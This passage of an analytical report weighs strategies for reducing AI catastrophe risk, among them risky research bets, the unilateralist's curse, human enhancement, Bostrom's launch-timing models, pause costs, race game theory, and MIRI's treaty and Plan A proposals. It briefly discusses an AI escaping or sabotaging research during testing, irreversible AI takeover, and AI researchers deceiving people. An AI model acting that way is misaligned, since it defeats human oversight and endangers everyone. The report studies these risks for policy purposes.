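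This makes it important to estimate *p* accurately. In the table, the risky plan raises the chance of success by 6.5 percentage points for a side that needs a score of 3, but lowers it by 15 points for a side that needs −1. Someone should therefore take the plan only if they are at least 70% sure of being behind, or 94% sure for the version with a mean of −1. The median answer in Bensinger's survey, 30%, is far below both thresholds.

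Finally, the extra spread has to include results good enough to succeed. A plan that scores either 2 or −2, with equal probability, has the same mean and spread as the risky plan in the table. But it never scores above 3, so it is worse than the safe plan. A radical new technique for training chatbots could be a great success or a great failure by ordinary standards and still have no chance of working on a system smarter than its developers. Anyone proposing a bold project should be able to describe a result that would be good enough and explain how the project could reach it.

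### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups could each carry out an act that would in fact do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that nobody acts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so somebody acts 65% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and described it mathematically. If an act's true value is *V*, each of *N* people estimates *V* plus a random error, and anyone with a positive estimate goes ahead. The chance that at least one person acts is

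*1 − F(−V)^N*

where *F(x)* is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If *V* is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person alone acts about 16% of the time, but a group of four produces at least one actor about half the time.

In this model, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish and people's estimates are right on average. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one of them, Thomas Austin, to think it was a good idea. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

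Pessimism about AI makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because people who think there is little left to lose will approve acts that others would reject. If ten groups decided independently, and pessimism raised each group's chance of wrongly approving an act from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one would act would rise from 65% to 89%. The risk is greatest for a pivotal act, in which one group tries to end the danger from all other AI developers.

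Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may not settle the disagreement and is sometimes dangerous. They can also become more cautious as the number of possible actors grows. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points to a similar problem in auctions, where the winner valued the item more than every other bidder did and so may have paid too much. A sensible bidder bids lower to allow for this. In one version of the model, where both the values of acts and people's errors have a standard deviation of 1, someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate. Each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

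The remaining remedy is for everyone to follow the group's decision, including people who still disagree with it. In the example of the ten groups, a majority vote would wrongly approve the act only about once in 7,000 times. That figure depends on the groups making independent errors, so a vote is much less useful among people who learned the same arguments from one another. If the groups can't communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. American microbiologists set a precedent for waiting in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA. They held off until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines the following February.

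The main objection to a rule against acting alone also comes from history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede such a rule might have made the past worse. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have done so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failures, and that earlier societies may have been much too deferential to authority. The historical record is also weaker evidence where extinction is at stake, because it can only include mistakes that humanity survived.

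By the same arithmetic, independence is better when an idea is good and its failure would hurt nobody. Suppose each of ten funders has a 10% chance of recognising a good theoretical idea. A researcher who can apply to all of them has a 65% chance of being funded, whereas a majority of them would almost never approve the idea. Acting alone is therefore much easier to defend for a mathematician with an unpopular theory than for a laboratory that wants to build a more powerful AI.

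### Making people more intelligent

Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that people at their present level of ability shouldn't attempt alignment. They would prefer to find ways to make humans more intelligent and leave the problem to the enhanced humans. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that he didn't expect there to be enough time for this, but favoured starting anyway.

TsviBT's *FAQ*, from August 2026, argues that methods that work on adults, such as brain implants, drugs or gene editing, would probably not be faster than reprogenetics, even though reprogenetics would take at least a generation. Researchers can already look for genes that affect intelligence by comparing living people, but they have no similar data on changes to adult brains. An experiment on such a change might take a year and produce one data point. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's. TsviBT would consider joining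 a project on adult methods if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but expects the work to take decades without one.

A commenter on the *FAQ* doubted that reprogenetics was so well founded. Studies find many small genetic effects on intelligence, but nobody knows whether these still add up without side effects when a child has a great many of them. Measuring the side effects could also take decades.

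Even if reprogenetics works, it will probably come too late. Suppose the first such children are born in 2031 and begin to contribute at the age of 20, in 2051. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next 25 years, there is a 28% chance that they will start before it arrives. At 10% a year the chance is 7%, and at 20% it is 0.4%. TsviBT thinks confidence that AGI will arrive soon is unjustified, because current models copy skills from human examples and people remain well ahead at forming new concepts. METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes a long delay harder to count on.

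Enhancement is much more promising alongside a halt because it could raise *g*, the chance in the earlier formula that a halt ends well. If *h* is 10% and enhancement raises *g* from 40% to 60%, it adds 2 percentage points to *p*, about as much as all the alignment research adds in the starting case. *New cause area* similarly puts a pause first but argues that people still need a way out in the long run. TsviBT adds that reaching such a way out a year earlier is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

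Enhancing human intelligence could lead people to build AI sooner, but it mostly avoids the other problems with high-variance bets. If it fails, it leaves almost everyone else's chances intact. Few people are working on it, and TsviBT compares being the 3,000th person in AI safety with being the third person trying to speed up enhancement.

Brain emulation, running a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain on a computer, is a riskier bet. TsviBT thinks it would work but is extremely difficult, very dangerous, and slower to develop than reprogenetics. An emulated person might be easier to trust than an AI, since they would start with human values and habits. But they could also run much faster than other people and gain enormous power over them, and even a kind person might then make a catastrophic mistake. Emulating many people and enhancing them slowly would reduce that danger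 but take longer. Partial success could also do harm if developers used what they learned about the brain to build better AI.

### Theory that few people work on

New theoretical research comes closer to the ideal high-variance bet. It could provide the missing idea that makes alignment possible. Failure would waste a few salaries and some years of work, but it would do little harm unless the research helped people build more capable AI. Theoretical research has a poor record so far, including at MIRI. TsviBT regrets having spent years on alignment instead of enhancement.

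Research projects that share an assumption can all fail together. If a funder supports 20 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of success, there is an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose all 20 rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being true, and each has an independent 20% chance of success if it is. Each project still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 4.9%. A funder who needs just one success should therefore support researchers who disagree with one another about the problem, including some whose assumptions the rest of the field rejects.

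A funder who thinks useful papers won't be enough should rank projects by their chance of an exceptional result. A project that is certain to publish three useful papers has little value to this funder. However, a vague proposal can seem high-variance only because nobody can say what it would achieve. Researchers can guard against this by describing early results that would persuade them to stop.

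### Handing the research to AI

Another bet is that AI systems will do most of the alignment research. People would check the work of systems they can still control, and use it to align the next, more capable ones. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher, then dissolved it in 2024. The idea is still attractive because it could produce a lot of research in the little time left.

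How much AI can speed up alignment research depends on how much of the work still proceeds at human speed. Suppose alignment needs 30 years of research at the present rate and there are three years left, so research has to go ten times as fast. If AI does 60% of the work almost instantly but the other 40% still proceeds at human speed, research goes only 2.5 times as fast, and three years produce 7.5 years of progress. For a tenfold speedup, no more than 10% of the work can remain at human speed.

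Judgement is likely to remain the slow part, and models did poorly at it in METR's tests. TsviBT expects a similar limit to slow the most important AI capabilities research, since the difficult part isn't writing code. That would leave more time. But if AI doubles the speed of capabilities research, the three years become one and a half, and alignment research has to go 20 times as fast.

If companies are going to build AI systems anyway, a laboratory takes on little extra risk by using more of them for alignment research and fewer for capabilities. But building more dangerous systems in the expectation that they will solve alignment is a gamble. If it fails, everyone bears the loss, and competitors with the same plan have a strong incentive to start before they can check the research. The worst result would be a convincing but mistaken solution, because people who believed it would stop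 looking for another one.

### Bostrom's "Hail Mary"

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) describes ways of giving an AI acceptable goals when the ideal ones are too hard to specify. The name comes from American football, where a Hail Mary is a long, desperate pass with very little chance of success. One version relies on the hope that civilisations elsewhere in the universe have already built superintelligent AIs with values somewhat like ours. Developers would design their own AI to do what it estimates those distant AIs would want. The AI would not need to communicate with them, and the developers would not have to define human values themselves.

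Bostrom's concept of "value porosity" concerns goals that such distant systems could influence using few resources. The AI might then accommodate their wishes through acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting one another's choices. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom led, presented this as an option for people who aren't confident they can ensure a good outcome when the time comes. The institute hoped it would make an "acceptable outcome" more likely.

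The proposal lowers the bar for success more than it increases the variance of outcomes, despite its name. In the table, lowering the required score from 3 to 2 raises the safe plan's chance of success from 0.13% to 2.3% and the risky plan's from 6.7% to 15.9%. Settling for an acceptable outcome can therefore help a cautious side as well as a desperate one.

For the plan to work, distant superintelligences must exist, enough of them must want something people would find acceptable, and the AI must estimate their wishes well. If each condition had an independent 20% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be less than 1%. Developers would also have to give the AI this unusual goal and make sure that it had really adopted it. Present training methods can't reliably do that even for much simpler goals, so the proposal leaves much of the alignment problem unsolved, although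 it avoids having to specify human values.

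## Whether delay is worth its costs

Several of these bets are attractive mainly because time is short, so it might be better to buy more time. Many people think that the worse the odds of aligning AI are, the stronger the case for waiting becomes. To test this, let *a₀* be the chance of success if people build smarter-than-human AI now, *a₁* the chance if they build it after a delay, and *s* the chance that the world gets through the delay without anybody defecting and without another catastrophe. Ignoring other costs, delay is better if

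*s·a₁ > a₀*

If *a₀* is 2%, *a₁* is 50% and *s* is 80%, delaying gives a 40% chance of a good outcome, compared with 2% for proceeding. (The earlier examples used the same 40% for *g*, the chance that a halt ends well.) If *a₀* is 80%, *a₁* is 90% and *s* is still 80%, proceeding is better, with an 80% chance compared with 72% for delaying. Delay makes AI safer in both cases, but in the second the improvement is too small to justify a 20% chance of losing everything during the wait.

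When *s* is 80%, a delay has to make success at least 1.25 times as likely to break even. That is easy for someone who starts at 2%, because 2.5% is enough, and impossible for someone who starts above 80%. Bad odds leave room for a delay to help but don't guarantee that it will. Two people described earlier both estimate 2%. The one who mainly blames time and institutions could hope for 50% if a delay fixed both. The one who is nearly sure that alignment is impossible would stay at about 2%, which the risks of waiting would reduce to 1.6%.

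The inequality slightly understates the value of delay because it counts every broken halt as a total failure. A country that defects after ten years could still use ten years of alignment research. But it might also be less careful than the countries that kept to the halt.

### When waiting does not improve the odds

If alignment is no more likely to succeed after a temporary pause (*a₁*) than before it (*a₀*), the pause only gives people more years of life before they face the same risk. Whatever justified the first pause would then justify another, so the choice is between never building such AI and accepting the risk.

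Let a world with successful AI be worth 1, extinction 0, and a world that never builds such AI *w*. Building it is worth *a₀* on average, so never building it is better if

*w > a₀*

Someone who thinks the world could be half as good without superintelligence (*w* = 50%) should refuse to build it unless the chance of success is above 50%. Someone who thinks *w* is only 1%, perhaps because people would never cure ageing or settle other planets, should accept a 2% chance. If the halt might fail, its benefit is smaller but the break-even point is the same. A halt that lasts with probability *k* and otherwise ends in the same gamble has a value of *k·w + (1 − k)·a₀*, which is larger than *a₀* only when *w* is.

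Few people can be sure that waiting won't help. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that research will raise the odds from 2% to 50%, and otherwise expects no change, should put *a₁* at 6.8%. With *s* at 80%, delay still gives better odds, 5.4% compared with 2%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern it.

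### What could raise the odds

More time would allow more research. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%. Thomas wants to use slower development to learn much more about how AI models work internally, give independent auditors practice at overseeing companies, and work out how to govern superintelligence. The auditing and governance work would also improve institutions, which matters to anyone who expects AI developers to ignore a solution to alignment.

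Researchers could also become more capable. Enhancing humans would take decades, so most plans for a shorter delay rely on AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith says human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, but points out that AI systems would also need time, even if they did most of the work.

Estimates of how much a delay would help are mostly guesses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which companies take 18 months to go from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In the example, careful regulation reduces that chance to about 40%, which raises the chance of success, as this report uses the term, from 25% to about 60%.

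In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculated how productive safety research would have to be for a one-year pause to cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan adds up the danger from each month into a total, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of *1 − e^−H*. A 75% risk corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. If each month of research reduces all later danger by 8.3%, a year's pause lowers *H* to 0.493. Existing models add 0.018 during the pause, for a total of 0.511, or a 40% risk.

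Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce the 40%, and nobody has measured it, so the calculation is no evidence that a pause would work this well. If research were half as productive, the same formula would give a risk of about 57%. If research achieved nothing, the risk would be about 76%, slightly higher than with no pause, because existing models would stay dangerous during the pause.

People who want a slowdown disagree about how long it should last. According to Gan, Amodei has argued that slowing down could give safety work another year or two. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI doing some of the research.

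The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with the research. In Gan's scenario, if development continues at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. But a late pause cannot undo a catastrophe that has already happened, and it depends on people recognising the right moment with only months left.

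### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, made the most detailed case against a long delay. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die of something. His models count only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years, while failure would kill them all at once. If the risk of failure is *x*, launching immediately gives them more years on average than never launching if

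*(1 − x)·1,400 > 40*

Launching gives people more years of life on average than never launching whenever the risk is below about 97%. This is the earlier break-even with *w* equal to 40/1,400, or 2.9%. Someone who puts the chance of success at 2% is just below the break-even, because launching would give people 28 years on average and never launching would give them 40. But if life after superintelligence were twice as good, launching would be worth the equivalent of 56 years, so for someone this pessimistic the answer depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

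Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let *R* be the initial risk and *r* the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is *m₀* (1/40) before superintelligence and *m₁* (1/1,400) after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

*t = (1/r)·ln[R(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. People should wait as long as the yearly fall in risk is worth more to them than the yearly chance of dying first. Some of Bostrom's results are in the table.

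| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 35.5 years |
| 10% | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 15.9 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 4.9 years |

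In each row, a higher risk never shortens the wait and usually lengthens it, as the claim about bad odds implies. But the speed of research matters just as much. At a 50% risk, people should launch at once if research is very slow, wait 9.4 years if it removes 10% of the risk each year, and wait 3.9 years if it removes half each year. At the 10% rate, everyone who waits should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at first.

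The top row contains no temporary pauses. Without progress, any pause followed by a launch gives an average lifespan between those from launching now and never launching. For someone at 2%, launching after a ten-year pause gives 30.7 years, compared with 28 for launching now and 40 for never launching.

The 97% threshold also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before, Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for little. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 72%.

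In a more elaborate model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have a system capable of AGI to study. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If such a system existed today, the best pause would last 1.3 years if the initial risk were 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it were 80% or more. After that pause, someone who began with a 99% risk would launch with about a 40% chance of killing everyone.

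Adding safety tests to this version lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%, because developers wait longer after bad results and launch sooner after good ones. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it.

A pessimist has good reason to reject the first half of that advice. In Bostrom's model, all the risk from AI comes at launch, so researchers can safely build a dangerous system and study it. Gan's model also includes the risk of training and running a stronger system. If an AI could escape or sabotage the research during testing, researchers would need to stop before building it.

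### Objections to counting only existing people

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people want not only long, pleasant lives but also for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he regards the view in his paper as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several moral views each have some influence, and that he would not endorse it as a complete account of ethics.

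Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way, they would have risked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a strong objection to letting people alive now decide for everyone who might live later, but it doesn't show that Bostrom has miscalculated what existing people stand to gain.

Even among existing people, some would gain much more than others from an earlier launch. By Bostrom's formula, with a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with five years to live should want a launch now, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to worse-off people would usually favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose.

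In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also thinks that considering only existing people lets Bostrom deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he ends with practical advice that other moral views might overturn.

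### If future generations count

In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of that future. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by more than one in a billion. The deaths of people alive today would still be a terrible loss, but they would hardly affect the total value at stake.

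On this view, the main argument against waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success with AI by just over 0.1% of its current value. Someone who puts that chance at 2% needs it to rise to just over 2.002%, while someone who puts it at 80% needs it to rise to just over 80.08%. A pessimist should therefore keep waiting for much smaller improvements than an optimist should.

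Binder modeled this kind of trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk. They might even respond to better safety methods by launching AGI sooner, which could cancel some of the benefit to everyone else.

### Deaths, other dangers and lost growth

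About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose successful AI would immediately prevent all these deaths, which is too generous because new treatments need trials and time to reach patients. If the chance of success is 2%, a year's delay would then lead to 1.2 million more deaths in expectation. The delay would save as many of the eight billion people now alive if it raised that chance by 0.016 percentage points. If the chance is 80%, the delay would lead to 50 million more deaths in expectation and would have to raise the chance by 0.62 points to offset them. These deaths are therefore a much weaker objection to delay for people who think success is unlikely.

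Medicine could keep using existing AI during a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. If better medicine helped people live longer without superintelligence, fewer would die while waiting for it. In the version of Bostrom's model where the system already exists and the initial risk is 80%, reducing the ordinary death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds would lengthen the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years.

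Other catastrophes could destroy humanity during a long delay. Suppose the chance of this is 1% each year, which would be very high. A delay that raised the chance of success from 2% to 50% would still be worthwhile if it lasted up to about 320 years, but one that raised it from 60% to 90% would be worthwhile only up to about 40 years. The yearly danger could rise during a halt, because existing AI might help people make biological weapons and more advanced AI would not be available to defend against them.

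Delay also has economic costs. In one of Gan's policies, a company spends a year only on safety research, then resumes development at its usual pace and puts all its spare computing power into safety. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and the risk of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) found that even at the low end of experts' estimates of AI risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger. Neither result depends on alignment being unlikely to succeed.

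### A pause that never ends

A temporary halt could become permanent. Officials might keep extending it, or the public might come to reject superintelligence altogether. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, as Bostrom notes. Someone who values a world without it at *w* should allow for a probability *q* that the halt never ends, so delay is better if

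*s·[(1 − q)·a₁ + q·w] > a₀*

Suppose *s* is 80%, *q* is 30% and *w* is 3%. For someone who expects a delay to raise the chance of success from 2% to 50%, waiting is worth 29%, compared with 2% for building now. Waiting would still be slightly better even if the halt were certain to be permanent. For someone who expects a delay to raise the chance from 60% to 90%, waiting is worth 51%, which is less than the 60% for building now. If there were no risk of a permanent halt, waiting would be worth 72%.

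The means of enforcing a halt could also make the world worse. Bostrom worries about a permanent control system that pushes politics towards totalitarianism, and about military exemptions that would leave AI development to less open institutions. Carlsmith is most concerned about concentrating power and unwisely giving up ground to authoritarian governments. He supports restraint, but accepts that these harms could sometimes outweigh its benefits even while a serious risk of misalignment remains. A pessimist should include a lasting tyranny in *w*, which could fall below zero if life under it were worse than extinction.

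### Unused computing power

If companies stop training stronger models but chip makers keep improving their products, computing power and better algorithms can build up during a pause. AI Futures Project calls this buildup "dry tinder" because AI could advance very quickly once the agreement to pause collapsed. The world would then have little experience with intermediate systems and little time to correct mistakes.

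Gan's equations model a scenario in which computing power doubles every six months and quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the speed of research. Development that would have taken 18 months without a pause takes about 11 if it resumes at full effort after a one-year pause, and about one month after a five-year pause. A real halt might slow the growth of computing power, since companies would have less reason to buy chips, but a government could stockpile chips in case the agreement failed.

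The extra computing power can make AI safer if companies have to use it for safety research. After a one-year pause, a company in Gan's scenario could repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving much more for safety. This works only if what researchers learn from today's models remains useful for stronger ones and the limits on development stay in force after the pause. If a long halt collapsed suddenly, those limits could disappear just when the most computing power was unused. The AI Futures Project has proposed a delay from 2030 to 2040 and suggests that countries should be able to destroy one another's computing power if the agreement breaks down.

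## Whether a halt could be reached and kept

A delay can help only if someone can bring it about, and for years most people who worried about AI assumed that no one could. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) caricatured the conversations she had heard. Worried people propose to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, then give up after fifteen years of work. When someone suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would require coordinating many people, and that they aren't delusional.

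They had reasons not to campaign for a halt. A campaign would mostly slow the companies and countries that listened to it, so less careful ones might develop advanced AI first. Politicians and voters might resist because they like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. A campaign might also turn AI researchers against the people trying to make AI safe. Yudkowsky thought that even a joint decision by the leading developers to stop would only delay the danger, because five others would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first developer gaining that ability.

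Earlier in 2022, a post on LessWrong compared the problem to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences, but it also seeks sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to win over nuclear scientists, because every year without an Iranian bomb is worth having. The writer argued that people who expect alignment to fail should likewise try harder to slow AI, though by persuasion rather than sabotage. The writer had tried this on EleutherAI, a group that released large language models for anyone to use. After an hour's argument, some members admitted that publishing one of their techniques had been a bad idea. Commenters objected that if this were done more widely, the researchers most likely to quit would be the ones who care most about safety, which would leave AI development to those who care least.

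Grace pointed out that people often hold back valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without a treaty, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried genetic modification. Coordination can also be much easier than agreeing on a treaty. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because nobody wants to eat it. If building advanced AI would kill the builder, spreading that information could do much to discourage people from building it.

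Few of Grace's examples promised a decisive military advantage to whichever country went first. Nuclear weapons did, and several countries built them. Her complaint about double standards is harder to answer. The same people who saw the enormous difficulties of alignment as a reason to work harder saw the difficulties of a slowdown as a reason not to think about it.

### The race as a game

Whether a halt would last depends on what each developer could gain by breaking it. Grace described this with a game between two players, such as two countries. A country that builds advanced AI loses 1 unit. If only one country builds it, that country takes 10 units from the other. But if either country builds it, there is some chance that the AI destroys everything, in which case both lose 10, on top of the 1 that any builder loses. Grace worked out the payoffs for a 50% chance of destruction. The table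 adds a lower and a higher chance and gives one country's average result.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | It builds alone | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 7 | −10 | −2 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 95% | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10.5 |

At 10%, a country does better by building, whether or not the other does. It gets 7 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −2 instead of −10 if the other builds. Both countries therefore build and end up with −2, although they would have had 0 if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to stop would help both, but each would gain by cheating, so the agreement will last only if somebody can detect and punish cheating.

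At a 50% chance of destruction, a country should still build if the other does, but it does better by holding back if the other holds back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Stopping together is stable because neither country wants to break the agreement as long as it trusts the other to keep it. At 95%, a country shouldn't build even if the other does. With these payoffs, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at a 45% chance of destruction, and neither country has a reason to race once the chance reaches 90%.

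Grace's payoffs are invented, and they make losing to a rival as bad as extinction. If extinction were a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the assurance game would begin at an extinction risk of about 8%. A halt could therefore be stable even if governments were less pessimistic than MIRI and put the risk at 10%, as many experts do, provided they think extinction is much worse than losing to a rival.

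An assurance game can still end in a race if the countries don't trust each other. Let *d* be the chance of destruction. With the payoffs in the table, and *d* between 45% and 90%, a country should hold back if its confidence that the other will do the same is greater than

*(9 − 10d)/(10d)*

A country that puts the chance of destruction at 50% has to be more than 80% confident that its rival will halt before it does better by halting too. The confidence it needs falls to 50% if it puts the chance of destruction at 60%, and to 12.5% if it puts it at 80%. Better inspections can therefore partly make up for weaker evidence of danger, and stronger evidence can partly make up for worse inspections. But both countries need to believe the danger is high. If one puts the chance at 20%, it will build whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 60% will then do better by building as well.

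Even when a rival is certain to race, racing back may be a mistake. In a more elaborate model, Grace let each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed, and half of each side's safety work also helps the other. The other side's best choice is to put everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first, because its work brings the winner halfway to full safety. Grace warned that the results depend heavily on the inputs. The example also assumes that the rival will use others' safety research, which pessimists about institutions may doubt.

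Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar dilemma among companies. A government can end it by requiring all its companies to stop at once. Nobody has that authority over governments, so an international halt has to rely on inspections, incentives and threats.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, governance researchers at MIRI, have drafted a treaty for a long halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The researchers estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the US paused alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped but did nothing about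 everyone else. The coalition would therefore press all other countries to join, offering benefits such as security and access to permitted AI, and imposing sanctions if necessary.

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

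To check that nobody was cheating, governments would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and inspectors would follow new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At those sites, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones.

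The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without approval. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes.

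Countries would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project, which the main proposal does not specify. The halt would last until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades.

The obvious obstacle to a halt is that the governments don't want one. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor China was worried enough to agree, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as exchanging information. They also think their proposal would work technically if governments adopted it now, but might not if they waited. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models. METR's estimate of how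 much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic suggests this point may be close.

### Plan A

The main alternative to a decades-long halt is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the US and China agree to slow AI down. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, both countries first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs. After long negotiations they resume training, but companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

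The scenario assumes an unusually wise American government but tries to portray China realistically. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the plan, China has two reasons to agree. It shares some American worries about losing control, and it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The two countries would track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side could audit the other. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, report that the technology might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

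Both countries would then raise the permitted level of capability together, and pause again in the mid-2030s when AI roughly matched the best human experts. They would keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue. But the planners would rather finish within a decade or two, because they don't expect the agreement to last forever. Russia suspended its part in its last nuclear arms treaty with the US in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

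Plan A and MIRI's agreement differ most over whether to build AI at the level of top experts before anyone has solved alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it by themselves in a decade, but thinks a billion AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might do so in a few years, if they were aligned and not deceiving anyone. Scher and colleagues think early AGI is unlikely to be either aligned or controllable enough to be useful, and call the idea "an irresponsible gamble". Someone who puts the chance of alignment at 2% because time is short can reasonably prefer Plan A, but not if they think present methods can't produce trustworthy AI at all, because then the AI researchers couldn't be trusted either.

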